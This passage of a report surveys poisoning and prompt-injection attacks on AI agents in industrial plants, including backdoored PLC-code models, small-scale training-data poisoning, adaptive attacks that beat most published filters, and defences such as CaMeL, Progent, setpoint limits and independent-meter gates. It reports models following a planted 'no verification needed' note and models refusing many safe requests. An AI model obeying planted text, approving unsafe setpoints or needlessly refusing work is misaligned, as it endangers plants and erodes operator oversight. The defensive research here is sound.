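The 83% measures only what the models wrote. Before the fault could damage a machine, an engineer would have to accept the program and load it onto a PLC, and any separate protection system would have to fail to stop the fault. Once loaded, the program would run without the language model, so replacing the poisoned model wouldn't remove the fault.

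Testing the program in simulation first, as Köhle and colleagues suggested, would catch the false shutdown limit only if the simulated furnace got hot enough to reach it. Generated code can also be faulty without an attack. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* describes work in which GPT-4 often wrote PLC code that wouldn't compile or lacked safety components. Adding formal verification, which checks a program mathematically against stated requirements, raised the share of successful programs from 50% to 72%. If a backdoor removed a safety function, engineers could easily mistake the gap for an ordinary omission.

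An and colleagues found existing defences ineffective because their trigger looked harmless. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a different approach. It examines the model's attention, which determines which parts of the input most influence the next piece of output. In a backdoored model, the trigger tends to capture attention almost regardless of the rest of the input. A plant could look for this pattern in a model it had downloaded, but probably not in one it used through a commercial service. Microsoft's example is a model that writes a hostile sentence instead of a poem, a much more obvious change than one wrong limit in a control program.

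None of these studies tested whether a poisoned tool or repository could mislead an agent that writes PLC programs. An integrator's shared library of control code would be an obvious place to test this.

### What 250 documents can do

An attacker could also poison the data a developer uses to train a model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor. The number stayed nearly constant across the models they tested, which had 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

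An attacker appears to need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. In a collection of 1 million documents, 250 are 0.025%, but in a collection of 100 million they are only 0.00025%. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) conclude in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* that larger models might become easier to poison, because their developers collect more data while the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same.

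The backdoor, however, was very simple and made the model produce gibberish when a chosen phrase appeared. In the robot system, gibberish wouldn't form a valid command, so the robot would probably stop responding. An unresponsive agent can be a serious problem in a plant, but the attacker wouldn't control what the machine did. To set the furnace to 225 °C, a poisoned model would have to write a valid command with a wrong but believable value and otherwise behave normally.

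The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could steer control decisions with 250 documents. The robot study used 300 poisoned examples, more than a third of its training set, to produce a single left turn, and the attack failed when the examples had the wrong format. But the researchers didn't look for the smallest number that would work, so fewer could be enough. Further training might not remove such a backdoor, since Karlsen and Eilertsen cite earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training.

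### The turbine that may never have overheated

Some published examples of poisoned industrial models appear to be illustrations rather than real incidents. *Downsides of Smartness*, for example, describes a model that downplays turbine overheating alerts. An aerospace company supposedly trained it on altered maintenance logs from several vendors, and nobody noticed for a long time. The passage is in the past tense, as if this had happened, but it names no company and gives no date, data or measurements.

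The same paper describes a contractor who altered a power company's model so that it overloaded parts of the grid, again without checkable details. Another example, about a model that leaks images of defects from a factory, begins with the word "Imagine". The turbine passage mentions real-world poisoning cases in a 2023 work by Qi and others. Anyone citing the turbine example should call it hypothetical unless they find the incident in that work or another original source.

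The closest measured case concerns computer security. Karlsen and Eilertsen trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to label invented security alerts as malicious or benign. The poisoned training set included 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labelled benign.

| Synthetic IT security alerts | Llama: overall accuracy | Llama: target's malicious alerts called benign | Qwen: overall accuracy | Qwen: target's malicious alerts called benign |
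|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Trained on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Trained on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

A security team that compared the poisoned model only with the untrained one would see a large improvement and might install it. But the experiment is weak evidence of a targeted backdoor. In the clean data, 85% of alerts were benign, so a model that called everything benign would have scored about 85%, slightly better than both poisoned models. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often those models caught malicious alerts from other users, so the models may have been dismissing nearly all malicious alerts. Even the cleanly trained Qwen model missed 71% of the target user's malicious alerts.

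A plant that tests a downloaded model on its own alarms could avoid this uncertainty by counting missed alarms separately for each machine. If the trigger were one pump's name, the missed alarms for that pump would expose it, even though the model's overall accuracy might still look good.

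## Protections that limit what a poisoned agent can do

Plant operators can't inspect every document, log, sensor and software component well enough to keep all poison out, so they also have to limit what a poisoned agent can do. Filters and detectors work only if they can recognise the poison. Designs that separate instructions from data don't need to recognise it, but operators have to know which sources to distrust. Limits on commands apply regardless of what the agent has read or concluded. The experiments below used office tasks, benchmarks or simulations, not working factories.

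### Filters against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a filter on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can change the attack when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). For most of these defences, the reported attack success rates had originally been near zero.

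In the automated attacks, a program writes several versions of the planted text, tests each against the defended model, scores the results, and repeats the process with new versions based on the best ones. Because every test includes the defence, the program selects text that gets past it. The attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time.

| Defence against prompt injection (tests outside industry) | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
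|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

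With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. In a competition, over 500 human participants collectively broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69%.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see the score the detector gave each attempt. An outsider might lack these advantages. Someone emailing a forged work order to a plant wouldn't see the score, but could buy the same commercial filter and rehearse on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A plant could reasonably run one for that purpose, but a low attack success rate on a fixed test is a poor reason to let an agent write setpoints.

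Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search, but researchers still tested defences mainly against simpler, handwritten attacks. They also found that many defences do well on benchmarks by suppressing what the agent reads, which fails when the agent needs that information to choose its next step. Maintenance agents usually need that information.

### Planning before reading

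An alternative is to let the agent read anything but keep that material from determining which actions it takes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model sees only the trusted user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The other reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check those labels against the plant's rules.

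The forged explanation in the alarm log therefore can't add a setpoint change to the program, although the operator might still read it and act on it. The forged bulletin still works if no rule covers its contents, because the program already has to look up a temperature and set it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the general point that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not necessarily the data those actions use.

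CaMeL's labels allow a stricter rule. The plant could require every baking temperature to come from its controlled recipe database. The interpreter would then reject any temperature taken from a bulletin, even a genuine one, until someone updated the recipe, which may be what the plant wants. But the rule would not stop an attacker who alters the recipe itself, because the wrong temperature would still be correctly labeled as coming from the database. Similarly, the provenance monitor in the maintenance experiment accepted falsified sensor data.

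False data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. If the program raises the setpoint when the parts are too cold and otherwise leaves it alone, a false thermometer reading can determine whether the setpoint is raised. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, which only rules out steps the program didn't include.

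Their main finding is that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate to one another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. The first agent read the database and the coordinating agent summarised the result, both without changing their plans. The label on the data was lost when the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and followed the hidden instruction. The peer version of Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory could have the same weakness, because messages there also arrive where a user's request would go.

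The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving agent's planner receives the instructions but not the data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a value from a tool. The tests covered 949 attacked tasks per model, in email, banking, travel and team chat.

| Average over five models | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
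| Attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. However, the attacks weren't a hard test for the best models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as general resistance. The design is a better reason to trust the result of zero successful attacks, because its protection doesn't depend on how the hidden instruction is worded.

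On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of tasks in looking after industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. Tasks fail partly because the planner has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return. The study shares an author with CaMeL. It measured attacks only on the office tasks, so CaMeL's protection on industrial tasks remains an inference.

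This approach works poorly for fault-finding because the choice of each measurement usually depends on the result of the last one. A plant could still use it for routine jobs, such as setting up a batch, where someone can list the steps in advance.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent's tool calls without changing its reasoning. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and ordinary software blocks every other call. For one batch, the policy might allow the agent to set furnace 3 to between 195 and 205 °C. The software would then block a call for 225 °C, whatever caused the model to make it.

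Writing a policy for every job would be tedious, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. That model can also read poison. Progent therefore passes each revision to a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules is contained in another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set under the revision, the change takes effect automatically only if

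A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Shrinking the range from 195–205 °C to 198–202 °C meets this condition, but widening it to 195–230 °C doesn't, so that change needs approval. In the tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with no notable drop in completed tasks. On a second benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The attacks that still succeeded mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

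The 1.0% result shows that GPT-4o, the policy-writing model, seldom proposed a rule that let the benchmark's attacks through. It does not measure the solver's guarantee, which never stopped anything in this test because Shi and colleagues deliberately simulated a careless user who approves every widening of the policy. An adaptive attacker might do better against GPT-4o. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening, no attack succeeded.

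Progent gives an advisory agent little protection because it does not address attacks that change only the agent's text. If the model that writes the policy takes the permitted range from the forged bulletin at the outset, that range will include 225 °C. To prevent this, the plant itself would need to enter the correct range as a fixed rule, which Progent supports and no later revision can override.

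### Limits on what reaches the furnace

Control systems already use fixed rules of this kind to check the values that operators type. In the SANS survey report, Hoffman recommends the same checks for AI. According to Help Net Security, he wants plants to reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range and require a person's approval for safety-related changes.

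A simpler protection is to remove the agent's write access. A read-only agent can't change the furnace temperature, and a plant that wants only advice has no reason to give it more access. The plant has to enforce this by removing the write permission from the agent's account or by using a one-way link from the control network to the agent's network. A poisoned read-only agent can still mislead people with bad advice or fail to report an alarm.

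If the furnace agent has write access, the recommended checks apply to its request for 225 °C. That temperature is within the furnace's range of 150 to 230 °C but outside the recipe's range of 195 to 205 °C. The invented plant also limits setpoint changes to 2 °C a minute.

| Check | Result for a request to go from 200 to 225 °C |
|---|---|
| Equipment limit | Passes, because 225 is below 230 |
| Rate limit | Slows the change: (225 − 200) / 2 = 12.5 minutes |
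| Normal range | Raises an alert, because 225 is above 205 |
| Human approval | Depends on whether the plant classes the change as safety-related |

The rate limit gives someone time to respond but doesn't prevent the change. The setpoint leaves the normal range after 2.5 minutes and reaches 225 °C ten minutes later. If nobody answers the alert, the batch spoils. A plant could avoid this by holding the setpoint at 205 °C until somebody answers. The approval rule might not help, since a brittle coating threatens the product but poses no immediate danger to staff.

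An attacker who knows the limits can still make the agent request harmful values within them. Suppose a furnace bakes several coatings at temperatures from 180 to 220 °C, and the plant sets one normal range for all of them. An attacker could then get 220 °C accepted for one coating even if its recipe allows at most 205 °C. Setting a separate range for each recipe would block that request but still allow 205 °C. If the furnace drifts 3 °C either side of its setpoint, some parts will then bake at 208 °C, above the recipe's limit.

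A temperature limit wouldn't detect harmful actions that involve no unusual value, such as leaving a batch in for too long, skipping an inspection or clearing a genuine alarm. An attack can also change the limits themselves. If the plant recalculates its normal range from the historian, a few batches at 207 °C will widen it. If it copies the range from supplier documents, the forged bulletin can change both the temperature the agent requests and the limit used to check it.

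The last barrier should therefore be a safety system that shares neither sensors nor software with the agent. A separate cut-off with its own thermometer would shut down the heating at 230 °C. This would protect against the worst combination described earlier, in which the bulletin and a false reading from the wall thermometer bring the parts to 250 °C. The cut-off would not trip at 225 °C, because it is meant to protect people and equipment, not the coating.

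Even this barrier fails if an attacker can rewrite it. The FBI, CISA and five other US agencies describe real attacks of this kind in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), advisory AA26-097A, updated in July. The attackers connected to PLCs exposed to the internet, copied their project files (the control program and its settings), and then changed or deleted parts of the logic. This disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting operators. At one site, the altered program kept the logic for downstream functions but overrode instructions that held the process within safe limits.

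The advisory shows that a limit programmed into a PLC protects the plant only while the program is intact. The advisory doesn't involve language-model agents, so it isn't evidence of agent poisoning. The FBI and its partners advise plants to take PLCs off the public internet, compare the running program with a known good copy, and keep the controller's physical mode switch in the run position, which prevents remote changes to the program. Staff should check the program before turning the switch, because the switch also locks in whatever program is already loaded. An agent that writes PLC code should not be able to get around that switch.

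### Checks that need their own evidence

A check on the plant's physical state can catch harm that a fixed range misses, provided it has accurate data on that state. Xia tested what happens without accurate data, in a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. An operator, a program or an agent can request that some installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A gate predicts the resulting voltages and blocks the request if any would exceed 1.05 times its nominal value.

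The attacker falsifies the data that the solar installations report through their vendors' cloud services. Few other instruments measure the same quantities, so the state estimator follows these readings closely and the residual hardly changes, as in the example of the three flow meters. The largest change to a reported voltage was typically only 0.53%, but that was enough to make the gate approve 95% of unsafe requests. The gate and the proposer agreed because both had received the same false data.

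The alternative gate consults up to four customers' electricity meters, which report through a different channel. It picks the places where the request should raise the voltage most and applies this test at each one:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

In a hypothetical example, the falsified estimate gives a voltage of 1.030 and the request would add 0.015. The ordinary gate predicts 1.045 and approves the request. The new gate uses the independent meter's reading of 1.040, so it predicts 1.055 and refuses. Before approving a request, the gate can also carry out a quarter or half of it and compare the resulting change in voltage with the predicted change. This trial step helps when the grid's records are wrong, but it doesn't protect against false readings.

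| Gate (simulated power grid) | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same after asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, only compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters used in the test above, plus a trial step | 3% | 22% |

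Asking the same source twice achieved almost nothing, because the attacker repeated the false values. Xia also tried feeding the independent readings into the state estimator with everything else, but the estimator averaged the true readings with the false ones. When both gates refused safe requests at the same rate, the one using the estimator let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct test.

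The gate blocked 22% of safe requests, which is a high rate, but the study tested only requests close to the limit, by design. The gate would almost never block a safe request further from the limit.

The first version of the independent gate also did badly against attackers who knew how it worked. It predicted the rise using a model that relied on the installations' reported output. The attacker reported that the installations were already near full power, which made the rise look small, and 87% of unsafe requests passed. Xia then calculated the rise from the limits the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't alter. The best attack in the test still got 20% of unsafe requests through, but only 1.7% of those that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent. Errors in the grid's records were harder to deal with. When a solar installation was listed on the wrong phase, the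 gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the same records were used to match the meters to the grid.

The same test would help when the furnace's parts thermometer reads 25 °C low and the agent requests an increase of 25 °C. A check that uses that thermometer calculates 175 + 25 = 200 °C and allows the increase. A check that uses the wall thermometer calculates 200 + 25 = 225 °C and blocks it. If the attacker has falsified the wall thermometer's reading instead, the parts thermometer's reading reveals the error. This protection works only if the two readings reach the check by separate routes, not through a shared gateway or historian.

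Xia also put the language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in charge of the requests. When they had access to the independent meters and no gate, they usually read the meters without being told to, and approved none of 174 unsafe requests in full while the solar data were false. But a planted note saying that verification wasn't required led Haiku to approve two of 29 unsafe requests and Sonnet one. The gate blocked all three. The models were also cautious, allowing only 68% to 76% of the safe power increases, compared with 96% for the gate combined with a simple program that trusted the estimate.

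In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool, and did so in 93% and 100% of runs respectively. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce violations, because gate errors caused nearly all of them. Giving an agent independent evidence therefore helps even without enforcement. Enforcement adds protection when poisoned text leads the agent to skip the check. The study covers one simulated grid and one family of models, and its attackers didn't adapt to the agents' habits.

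### What a person can catch

An experienced operator who sees a request for 225 °C next to a recipe for 200 °C will probably ask why, even if the agent has a persuasive answer. People can also call the supplier, walk to the furnace or remember that a similar bulletin turned out to be wrong. Human review had a perfect score in Progent's tests, which supports using it, although those reviewers knew they were looking for inappropriate permissions.

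Plant operators would see malicious requests among many harmless ones. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and each needs approval, an operator on a 12-hour shift gets a request about every seven minutes. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, attacks will be 50 days apart on average, and by then the operator may be approving requests out of habit. In veganmosfet's demonstration, the engineer had already chosen "always accept". In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy revisions needed approval. If the same share of the agent's changes needed it, operators would get 12 requests a day. During a plant upset, when many alarms arrive together, they may be unable to examine even a few requests properly.

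Operators also depend on their screens. According to the FBI advisory, the attackers altered PLC programs and the data on operator panels and SCADA displays. The advisory doesn't describe what the displays showed, so it's unclear whether they looked normal. An approver who sees a falsified temperature has no more information than the agent. Approvers may have even less if they read only the agent's summary and not the original documents.

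An approval screen would be more useful if it showed the current value, the requested value, the recipe's range, the document the requested value came from, and a reading from an independent instrument. The plant should also have a rule for what happens when nobody responds to an approval request. Holding the last safe setpoint is usually sensible for a furnace, but some processes become dangerous if nothing changes.

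### What official guidance asks for

CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology has four principles: understand the AI, consider whether the plant needs it, govern its use, and build in oversight and failsafes. These principles support most of the limits above, but they are general, so each plant has to decide its own normal range, how fast a setpoint may move, and which changes need a signature.

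Under IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, a plant groups its equipment into zones and permits communication between them only along defined paths called conduits. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that plants following the standards should face little risk from AI built into their control systems, because a zone blocks any connection not explicitly allowed.

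This would stop an agent from contacting an outside server, and it could have blocked the path from the engineer's inbox to the pump. It seems less effective against poisoned data, because the forged bulletin enters through the document system and the setpoint leaves through the agent's approved connection, both of which are permitted paths. A conduit controls which systems may communicate but doesn't check whether a temperature reading is true. In the same article, Mike Carr of the vendor Xona Systems recommends keeping AI tools away from direct access to production equipment and having a person approve any change they recommend for critical infrastructure. That goes further than network zones, but it sacrifices automation that some plants want.

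### Testing a plant's agent

A plant can test how well its own agent and protections work together by attacking them in a simulation or on a disconnected copy. The test should cover each entry point separately, because an agent that resists forged emails may still follow a forged bulletin.

| Entry point | What testers plant | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | A bulletin with a plausible wrong setting | The furnace receives the wrong setpoint |
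| Alarm or work-order text | A false explanation for a fault | The agent clears the alarm or cancels an inspection |
| Sensor | A reading that is wrong but within range | The process leaves its true safe range |
| Memory | A false lesson from an earlier job | A later task repeats the error |
| Tool or another agent | A false result in the correct format | The agent acts on it without other evidence |

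Testers should define harm before they start and judge it from the true state of the simulated plant, which neither the agent nor its checks can access. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can also fool the models that researchers use to score results, so a person should review at least a sample of the scores. Testers should also repeat each attacked run without the attack to separate the effect of poisoning from ordinary mistakes.

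The number of runs determines what a good result means. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If no attack succeeds in 30 test runs, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, and after 300 such runs it could still be about 1%. Testing five entry points 300 times each takes 1,500 runs, which is practical in simulation but not on a production line. These rates apply only to the attacks that the testers tried, so the testers should know how every protection works, have time to revise their attacks after each failure, and set aside some test cases that nobody used to tune the limits.

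A count of harmful decisions isn't enough by itself, since an agent that refuses everything will never cause any. The power-grid gate with a 1% margin came close to that. Besides harm, the plant should record:

- how many harmful requests the agent made, and how many got past the protections
- how many legitimate commands the protections refused
- how many decisions went to a person, and how long each took
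- how many normal tasks the agent completed

Without an attack, ConfGuard referred 8% of decisions to a person. For an agent that makes 200 decisions a day, that would mean 16 referrals, which would take 80 minutes to review at five minutes each. The plant should also measure this workload during an attack, because ConfGuard referred almost every decision when the false readings were extreme enough. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the tools or the limits, since any of these changes can reopen an attack route that was closed in the last test.
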